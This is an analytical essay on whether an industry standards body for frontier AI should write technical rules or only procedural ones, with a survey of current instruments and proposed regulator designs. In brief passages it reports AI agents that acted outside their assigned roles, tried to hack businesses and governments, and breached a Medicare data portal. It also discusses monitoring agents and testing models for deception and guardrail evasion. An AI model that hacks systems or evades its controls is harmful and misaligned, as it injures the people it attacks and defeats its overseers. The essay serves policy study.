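# Industry standards bodies for frontier AI: should they write technical rules or only enforce procedures?

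## What is the choice between substantive and procedural rules?

An industry standards body for frontier AI is an organisation through which the companies that build the most capable AI models would agree on safety rules and check that members follow them. Its designers have to decide early whether it may write substantive rules or only procedural ones. A substantive rule sets technical requirements, for instance that a model must fail a certain test of hacking skill before the public may use it. A procedural rule requires every company to assess its models, record the findings and have someone review them, but lets the company choose the tests, limits and safeguards. A company that takes every required step has therefore kept the procedural rule even if its model is dangerous, though it may have broken a substantive one.

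Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the category changes as models improve. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines these as models that could be capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, have published a safety framework, which is a company's own policy on the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "high" and "critical". Meta ties its thresholds to a decision to release the model, withhold it or stop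 developing it.

An ordinary standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes technical documents that experts have agreed on by consensus, but does not punish companies that ignore them. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, funded by industry fees, that both writes and enforces rules for its industry. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US brokerage firm must join. Thomas (2026), who advocates an AI version of FINRA, describes how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA writes the rules, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve them and can change them. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

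The question became urgent in 2026 because AI agents had begun to act outside the roles their developers gave them. Some had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). By mid-September OpenAI said that it, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also compares to Finra, the US financial regulator. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026), which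 left little time to decide what its rules would say.

### One danger, four rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern: its planning, its actions, or the results of those actions for other people. The four rules below are invented, but each resembles real regulations. They all address the danger that a model helps an attacker break into computer systems.

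A **design rule** specifies the action a firm must take (Coglianese and Lazer call it "technology-based"). For example, it might require every request to the model to pass through a classifier, a second program that looks for attempts to attack computer systems and blocks them. The inspector checks that the classifier is running on every route by which customers reach the model. The firm breaches the rule if any route lacks one, even if the model is too weak to hurt anybody, and complies if every route has one, even if attackers get past it daily. Coglianese and Lazer's main worry is that a firm which must buy one technology loses its reason to look for a better one. Some 400 scientists have signed a letter proposing something close to a design rule for a related danger, models escaping during tests. The letter asks that frontier models start out isolated from outside networks, according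 to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026).

An **outcome-based rule** sets the required result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require that a model with its safeguards on complete no more than two of a hundred standard break-in tasks, even when skilled testers have a week to get around those safeguards. The developer could meet this limit by using a classifier, retraining the model or removing the ability altogether. To check compliance, the inspector runs the test or watches an independent laboratory run it.

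The public cares about real break-ins, and the test is only a proxy for them. Coglianese and Lazer accept a proxy if it correlates well with the actual outcome, and some industries have gone further and set limits on the harm itself. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this figure with the thresholds in AI safety frameworks, which mostly describe a catastrophic scenario in words and seldom connect a test score to the likelihood or severity of harm. For now, an outcome-based rule for a frontier model would therefore limit what the model can do in a laboratory.

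A **procedural rule** applies at the planning stage. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach "management-based regulation". Before release, the developer must list the ways the model could help an attacker, test for each using a method it can justify, choose safeguards, record all this, and get a named executive to sign. The inspector reads the file, asks who did the analysis and compares dates. The developer breaches the rule if it skips a step or releases the model before the executive signs, but not merely because an attacker later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

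Food safety is the best-known case of procedural rules. Since the 1990s, US regulators have required meat and poultry plants to identify hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control those hazards, set their own limit for each point, and keep records. Regulators publish examples of hazards and responses but do not require any particular response.

The last version is a **duty to follow one's own framework**. The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the inspector compares the framework with the record of what the developer did. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to outside testing of any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Releasing such a model without that testing is a breach. If the framework does not cover cyberattacks, the developer cannot breach it on that subject.

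Coglianese and Lazer separate two duties that procedural rules can impose, making a plan and carrying it out. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to act on the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because those projects saved money. Food safety rules impose both duties on meat plants, because a plant whose bad meat is hard to trace has too little reason of its own to make a plan or carry it out.

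They set out the logic in a small model. Planning costs a firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings it a gain or loss *M*, which it learns only after planning. Without a regulator, the firm plans if its expected gain, *E(M)*, is larger than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. If *E(M)* is smaller than *C* but *M* would be positive, the regulator only needs to penalize failure to plan. If *E(M)* is larger than *C* but *M* turns out to be negative, the regulator must penalize failure to carry out the plan. They think the regulator most often needs both penalties.

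Penalizing firms only for failing to follow their plans can discourage them from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected gain becomes a loss of $100,000, so the firm prefers not to plan. A frontier developer whose only duty is to keep its published promises faces a similar incentive. An inspector can hold each commitment in the cyber section of its framework against it, so the easiest response is to promise less. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a duty to follow a plan must come with at least some requirements for the planning itself.

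### Two tests for choosing

In their account, which kind of rule works best depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how cheaply the regulator can measure the outcome or a good proxy for it. How alike firms are depends on both whether they operate in similar ways at a given moment and whether their technology stays stable over time.

| | Outcome easy to measure | Outcome hard to measure |
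|---|---|---|
| **Firms alike, technology stable** | Design or outcome-based rules | Design rules |
| **Firms differ, or technology changes** | Outcome-based rules | Procedural rules |

The bottom right corner applies when a regulator can neither identify the right safeguard nor see whether the safeguard worked. Even then, a procedural rule succeeds only if the regulator can tell serious planning from paperwork and check that the firm acts on its plans.

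Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that category. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too fast for design rules, and that the harmful outputs are often too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. This seems right for AI as a whole, which in their article ranges from cancer screening to social media, but less obviously right for frontier developers. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, and their products resemble one another much more than a juice plant resembles a slaughterhouse. But those products are not stable over time, so the case against design rules for frontier developers depends heavily on the pace of change.

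Measurement is also possible for only some risks. An inspector can score a model on hacking tasks but cannot watch what millions of users do with it. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this, because their tests for choosing a type of rule can apply to one part of a problem at a time. A standards body could reasonably write an outcome-based rule for hacking skill and a procedural rule for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

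### What a rule says, and who writes it

People often confuse this choice with the question of who writes the technical content, which could be the industry body, the government, an auditor or the company itself. Thomas would have the industry body write it and give a supervising agency the final say. Senator Maria Cantwell would have a government institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, write it and independent auditors verify compliance, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. Under the accord that the White House and leading developers announced in September 2026, each company sets up its own "robust internal controls" and an outside auditor evaluates whether it has adopted them, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

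Who writes a rule does not determine whether it is substantive or procedural. The US government wrote a long, detailed rule on chemical accidents, which lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. The rule is still procedural, because the plant decides what the instructions say. A developer that puts a numerical limit on hacking skill in its own framework, by contrast, has written technical content without a regulator's involvement.

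A body can therefore enforce a company's framework without endorsing it. A finding of breach means that the company did not do what it said it would. The Cato Institute mentions the view that, because the accord's commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission might punish a developer that breaks them. The commission could do so without judging whether the promised controls were any good. The risk is that outsiders may take a clean inspection as a verdict that the model is safe.

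The vocabulary makes the two kinds of rule harder to tell apart. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said in December that the accord's signatories would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. That phrase could mean minimum technical requirements or a list of steps to follow. Thomas's examples of "substantive" rules are a minimum period of testing before release and a requirement for red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Both look procedural in Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, since a rule requiring thirty days of testing, for example, sets no standard that the model must meet at the end of them.

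### Mixed forms

In practice the types overlap, and regulators combine them. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to have safety plans and also sets limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. The limits alone could not ensure that meat is safe, because laboratories test only a few samples and meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Coglianese and Crum would likewise allow narrow prescriptive rules for AI within a procedural regime, wherever a risk is specific enough.

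Thomas sketches a mixed rule for biological risk. A model that scores above a set level on the body's benchmark must undergo a specified set of further tests, and poor results mean more safeguards or no release. The cyber version would be a fixed procedure built around a prescribed test. Every developer would run the body's break-in tasks on each new model, and a score above a set level would trigger a review in which the developer proposes its own safeguards. The inspector would check both that the test was fair and that any required review took place. A developer would breach the rule by skipping the test or ignoring the score.

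How substantive a testing rule is depends on whether it sets a pass mark. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) treats performance requirements and validation methods as separate components of a standard, and a body could prescribe the methods without the requirements. Companies would then run the same test and get comparable scores, but each would decide what score was acceptable. OpenAI's proposal goes further, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would share capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and each would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing the next threshold. Their technical approaches could still differ.

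It is hard to decide how specific a procedural rule should be. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors cannot consistently apply a rule that asks only for "appropriate" testing, and that an inspector influenced by the firms can exploit its vagueness in their favour. But a rule that spells everything out removes the freedom to adapt that made a procedural rule attractive. The US Food and Drug Administration has tried a middle course. Its binding rule for seafood and juice plants is general, and a longer guidance document describes plans the agency would probably accept. A plant may do something else if it can show scientifically that its method is equally safe. An AI body could likewise require a suitable break-in test, publish one that it would accept, and put the burden of proof on any developer that prefers another. But companies may come to treat the published test as compulsory, which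 would make it a substantive rule in practice.

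## What kind of rules do frontier developers answer to now?

The main instruments that frontier developers answer to in America and Europe are an international management standard, a European code, laws in California and Illinois, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. None of them sets a pass mark for a test of hacking skill or any other dangerous ability. They differ a good deal in what happens to a company that breaks them, but much less in the type of rule they contain.

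### A management standard and an industry forum

ISO/IEC 42001 is the general international standard for organisations that build or use AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its work, not how well the product performs. Its central requirement is "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" a system for managing AI. To meet it, a company adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibility to named people, assesses risks, considers how each AI system could affect people, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results.

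The standard comes closest to technical content in an annex of 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and keeping logs while a system runs. A company may leave controls out if it writes down why. An accredited certifier then checks that the management system exists and works as the company describes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A hospital that uses a chatbot to book appointments could obtain one too, because the standard contains no test that only a frontier model would face. The standard is almost purely procedural. It is also voluntary, though a company that stops following it risks losing its certificate and perhaps some customers.

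The developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's guidance is much more specific to frontier models than ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what a safety framework should contain, how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how to set capability thresholds. A regulator could turn much of this into technical rules, but the Forum offers it as advice. It does not inspect its members' models or fine members that ignore the guidance.

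The closest thing to an obligation is a March 2025 agreement in which the members set terms for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It covers only what the companies tell one another, so a member could comply fully and still release a dangerous model after warning the others.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risk. The Act states these duties in general terms. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that spells out these duties in more detail.

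Signatories of the safety chapter promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". For each model, the developer first identifies the risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates each risk, and compares the estimate with measurable risk tiers it defined beforehand. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

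Under that last condition, a developer that takes every step and still finds an unacceptable risk has to stop. This resembles an outcome-based rule, except that the developer decides which risks are unacceptable. Two companies could get the same score on the same test, reach opposite decisions, and both comply with the code, provided each can justify its tiers. The words "state-of-the-art" limit this freedom somewhat, because an official can ask why one company uses a weaker test than its rivals. The expected quality of testing can therefore rise without anyone rewriting the code.

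The code is most substantive on security. An appendix lists specific measures to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A signatory may depart from a listed measure only if its alternative achieves the same objective. This arrangement resembles the American guidance for seafood and juice plants.

Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a developer that does so loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that does not sign the code has to show compliance some other way. When the code opened for signature, Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act lets companies rely on the code until formal European standards, which have been delayed, replace it.

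### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires some developers to follow their own frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models.

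The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of the weights, and incident response. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer describes its own approach to each subject. Requiring these subjects partly meets Coglianese and Lazer's objection to penalizing firms only for breaking their plans, because a developer cannot avoid a penalty by omitting one. But it can still promise very little on that subject. It can also lawfully drop an inconvenient commitment, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

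California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company these duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

California also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a future industry body published a break-in test, developers would have to explain publicly what they had done about it, but the law would not require them to pass it.

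SB 53 does not require an outside audit, though a separate Californian bill, SB 813, would give private verifiers a formal role. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An audit requirement is procedural because it sets who checks and how often, but not what counts as a safe model. Auditors still need a standard to check against. If they use the developer's own framework, they can find broken commitments, but it is much less clear whether they can judge if those commitments were adequate.

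### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main terms, which come in four layers.

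In the first layer, each company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and any problems are fixed. The third is an independent auditor or evaluator that the company brings in to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

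Suppose a company is training an agent that is good at hacking. Under the first layer, software might monitor the agent's network traffic and raise an alarm when the agent tries to reach an outside system. The internal team would check that the alarm goes off when it should. The auditor would repeat the check or review the team's records, and the directors would read both reports. The accord does not set how sensitive the alarm must be, or how skilled the agent may become before training stops. Because of the phrase "as intended", the auditor measures against the company's own intentions, so the third layer closely resembles the duty to follow one's own framework.

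One phrase in the first layer differs from the rest because it describes a result. The controls are meant to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a strict reading, this is an outcome-based rule that tolerates no failures. Such a rule would cover real incidents. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. But the accord provides no measure of success and no penalty for failure, so for now the phrase only states the purpose of the controls.

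Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, it creates no federal requirement, penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation for major developers. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even then, most technical choices would probably stay with the companies. Under the approach outlined in the National Law Review, regulators would set minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing methods and reporting, while developers and evaluators would work out many of the technical details.

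#### What the auditor has to test

According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, and no testing methods, auditor qualifications or criteria for independence. The company can choose and pay its own auditor, and need not publish the report. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee should do if the auditor finds a serious problem. The public may therefore have to take a company's word that its model passed, without knowing what the auditor tested.

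The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees part of this as a strength. Companies can pick an auditor with the right expertise without waiting for the government to license one, and the audit may reveal a flaw in a company's process before anyone gets hurt. Cato is less comfortable about who decides whether controls are "robust" and whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. It also raises the case of a new frontier developer that never signed. A court might eventually hold that developer to the four layers as customary good practice, but this would take litigation and time.

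The Cato Institute's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish broken promises became somewhat more plausible on 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the commission's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A promise to hire an auditor is fairly easy to enforce this way, because the company either hired one or did not. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, because the commission would have to decide what "robust" means.

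#### The December milestones

On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories and set deadlines. SpaceX had by then replaced xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a signatory. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place. The companies would also "aim to have" a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Standard. Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

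The dates make the accord easier to check, but its content changed less. An outsider can establish in January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas in October no one could have said the company was late. The end-of-December deadline for controls is only for announcing a process to put them in place. The auditor's job sounds wider than before, since the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety" and not only to assess controls, but the White House announced no test for the auditor to run. The order is also awkward, because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards it might use.

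Everything then depends on what those ambiguous minimum standards turn out to be. The word "internal" suggests that each company writes its own, which would make them just another part of its safety framework. Even a common list for all six companies would be substantive only if it included technical requirements, such as a minimum share of planted break-in attempts that monitoring software must detect. The White House statement does not name anyone to approve the standards. So far, the accord's milestones set a timetable but no technical rules.

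A less noticed promise in the accord is a more likely route to technical rules. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. Those meetings could produce common tests and limits, but the accord does not require any company to adopt them.

### Paris and Canberra

Two announcements in November 2026 came closer to promising technical standards. On 9 November, the Élysée, President Macron's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which governments, researchers and developers undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. "Common technical standards" would support it, along with evaluation tools and methods that keep pace with the models. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Signatories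 would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

This would make developers' scores comparable, which no existing instrument does, but it would not set a pass mark. The developers also promised to set up mechanisms for shutting their systems down. That promise is the closest any of these agreements comes to a design rule because it specifies a safeguard, though almost any kind of shutdown switch would satisfy it.

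Six countries and ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, so the leading developers have not all made the same voluntary promises.

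Australia announced a plan with legal force a day later. The government had learned of the Medicare breach only in September, three months after it happened. It now proposes to legislate "AI Standards" for every frontier developer that operates in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

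- maintain security controls through development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first five are procedural as announced. For example, they require a company to have controls without specifying which ones. The sixth could bring in substantive rules later, since a company would have to respond to whatever the updated standards contained. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, so public officials would have to decide what to test, rather than an auditor chosen by the company. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to do this would come from.

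The government has also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider changes to the criminal law, which could include an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model then causes. Such an offence would not need technical rules, because a court would decide afterwards which steps had been reasonable, and developers would learn what the law required from the first prosecutions.

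Another recommendation is to explore limits on how regulators may use what a company tells them about an incident. Without such limits, a company has a reason not to look hard for incidents, much as in Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning. The plan does not yet have a draft bill, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company, so any classification of it by type of rule is provisional.

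### How far the pattern is procedural

| Instrument | Who writes the technical content | Type of rule | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company, which selects from listed controls | Procedural | Loss of certificate |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Forum staff and member companies | Advice, some of it technical | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Mostly the developer; outside experts for security | Procedural, with some substantive security rules | Harder to show compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines |
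| California SB 53 | The developer | Follow one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (audit duty) | Not settled by the duty to have an audit | Procedural | None possible before the audits begin in 2028 |
| White House Accord | The company; perhaps later the signatories together | Procedural, with one outcome stated as an aim | No penalty in the accord; possible action by the Federal Trade Commission |
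| Paris Call | Governments, researchers and developers, in future | Procedural, with a loose design rule on shutdown | None stated |
| Australian plan | Developers at first; later the authors of updated standards | Procedural, open to substantive rules | "Significant penalties", not yet specified |

Every binding rule in the table lets the developer set the limit on what a model may be able to do. The laws contain many technical numbers, but none limits how dangerous a model may be. The figures of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations determine which models and companies the rules cover, and the 30 days in California's law are a deadline for paperwork. Europe's list of security measures is the clearest example of a technical requirement, but it concerns the theft of models, and computer security specialists had decades of practice at preventing theft before anyone trained a frontier model.

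Several of these instruments still assume that someone will write technical standards. Developers in California must explain how they use industry standards, Australia would make companies respond to updated ones, and the Paris signatories want common standards. The Frontier Model Forum has the expertise to draft standards but no power to make its members comply. The White House signatories have agreed to meet and write standards but have not created a body to adopt or enforce them.

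## Which designs for an industry regulator have been proposed?

Four proposals for an American frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA appeared between April and July 2026. Thomas made the first, and the others came from Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary. OpenAI and Anthropic published plans in June that would give the government more of the work. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body with no government supervision.

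The federal government's handling of new models that summer made a permanent regulator more attractive. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks, but developers still had no rule for future cases.

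### A private body under a public supervisor

Thomas's design is the most complete, and he revised it between April and July. In both versions, Congress would pass a law that requires every frontier developer to join the SRO, appoints a supervising agency, and gives the SRO's rules legal force. The scheme depends on compulsory membership because, Thomas argues, companies cut safety work when a cautious developer releases its models later and loses customers to less careful rivals. If every developer had to pass the same tests, being cautious would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

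In July he proposed that membership cover any organisation with a model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market met. He accepts that this figure measures the scale of training rather than a model's capability, and he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would make that change, because the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or hold board seats.

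The board changed more than any other part of the design. The April version gave every member company a seat, alongside independent directors. In July, Thomas instead had the companies elect a smaller group of governors and gave independents a majority of two or three seats. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas made the change partly to limit the board's size, since giving a dozen member companies a seat each would require a board of at least 26 to keep that majority. He also wanted to make it harder for a single company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals.

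An independent governor could not have a significant business relationship with a member company. To join the board, a candidate would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The agency could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a governor. This limit on removal matters to Thomas because, since the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the members of a private board.

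The SRO's own staff, rather than its governors, would draft the technical rules, with help from specialists on loan from the companies. The board and the agency would then approve them. The agency could also order a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was poor. Thomas expects that without that threat, the members would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. Stopping there would harm substantive rules more than procedural ones, because a test of hacking skill needs rewriting more often than a duty to keep records.

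Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a hundred of them would cost the SRO $100 million before it bought any computing power for its tests. In April he expected developers to pay fees. In July he instead proposed a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten the SRO's income, and the levy would also cover foreign models run on American machines. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy.

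#### What would happen to a dangerous model

Thomas's example of a mixed rule for biological risk requires further tests before a company releases a high-scoring model. In the April version, if a company released the model without those tests, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO did nothing, the agency could sue.

In the July version, examiners separate from the staff who design the tests would first seek a settlement in which the company fixes the problem. A company that disputed their findings could eventually appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court. The SRO would mostly impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or closer monitoring. The agency would concentrate on major violations that call for a large fine or for suspending a model already in use. The private body would set the pass mark, but the government would probably handle most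 withdrawals of released models.

Every model would have to pass the SRO's safety tests, including models used only inside a company. An internal model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Google and Hassabis focus on models about to go on the market.

Companies would still decide how to build their models and which safeguards to use to pass the tests. Each would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off an evaluation. These officers would sit on a committee with their counterparts from other companies and could raise concerns directly with the SRO's board.

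Thomas does not say what score should stop a release. He thinks any definition of a safe model that Congress wrote would be outdated by the next generation of models, so the law should only create a body that can work out the definition. He also allows for a more procedural version, in which outside auditors do the testing and the SRO sets requirements for the process, because compliance with a process is easier to verify than results.

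### Starting with procedures, or with voluntary tests

Google's policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) adopts much of Thomas's structure under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The FARO would be a private, industry-funded body with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google also uses 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder threshold for membership, but would let either the FARO or a government institute write the capability test that replaces it. Thomas would not let the industry body write that test.

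The main difference is that Google divides the work into two stages. In the first, each developer publishes and follows its own safety framework. The framework must define risk levels and the safeguards for each, protect the model's weights, plan for incidents, and set up internal oversight. An outside auditor checks once a year that the company has followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company also confirms to the FARO that it has followed its framework and applied "appropriate standards" for testing and safeguards.

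In the second stage, the FARO would adopt technical standards and benchmarks for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and independent auditors would test the models themselves. Google calls the early audits "procedural" and the later ones "substantive", so it treats the choice between the two kinds of rule as a matter of timing. That is sensible if good tests don't exist yet, but Google sets no date for the change and no standard of proof for a new benchmark. A developer that preferred the first stage could argue for years that the benchmarks weren't ready, especially if each new generation of models made the latest benchmarks obsolete.

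Google's conditions for the audits also favour the companies. Auditors would work only from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (a developer's summaries of what a model can do and how it was tested), so they would have trouble following up a suspicion. The company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public would learn little from it, though some secrecy is justified because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers.

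A month later, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes starting instead with voluntary tests of the models. Developers would share a model with a new Standards Body for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could take part while allowing much less time. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

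The Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests that bear on national security. Industry would provide most of the money for computing power and staff. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Thomas reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

Hassabis pays more attention than the others to tests going out of date. The body would update its evaluations regularly, perhaps every three months at first, and replace any that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It would develop the early tests in consultation with developers, and later build its own, which developers would not see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, intentionally or not, without making it safer in other situations. Hidden tests make this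 harder, but they also prevent a developer from checking whether a model will pass before submitting it.

He also uses benchmarks, instead of the number of training operations, to decide which models count as frontier models. Benchmarks track the danger more closely and exempt small developers whose models are well behind the leaders. However, a company can calculate training operations in advance but can score a model only once it exists, so it might learn quite late that its model needs a review.

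A high score would make a model subject to the rules, so it could not also be enough to fail the model, or no frontier model would reach the market. Passing would have to depend on safeguards and behaviour as well as ability. Hassabis suggests testing whether a model tries to get around its guardrails or deceive people. He also wants the assessment to ensure that AI-generated images carry a digital watermark and that a model's written reasoning stays readable to humans. These last two requirements are close to design rules because they specify a technique.

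The essay proposes that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation were serious enough. This power goes much further than testing, but Hassabis mentions it only briefly and does not say who would decide when to use it. An agreement among competitors to slow down would also raise antitrust questions.

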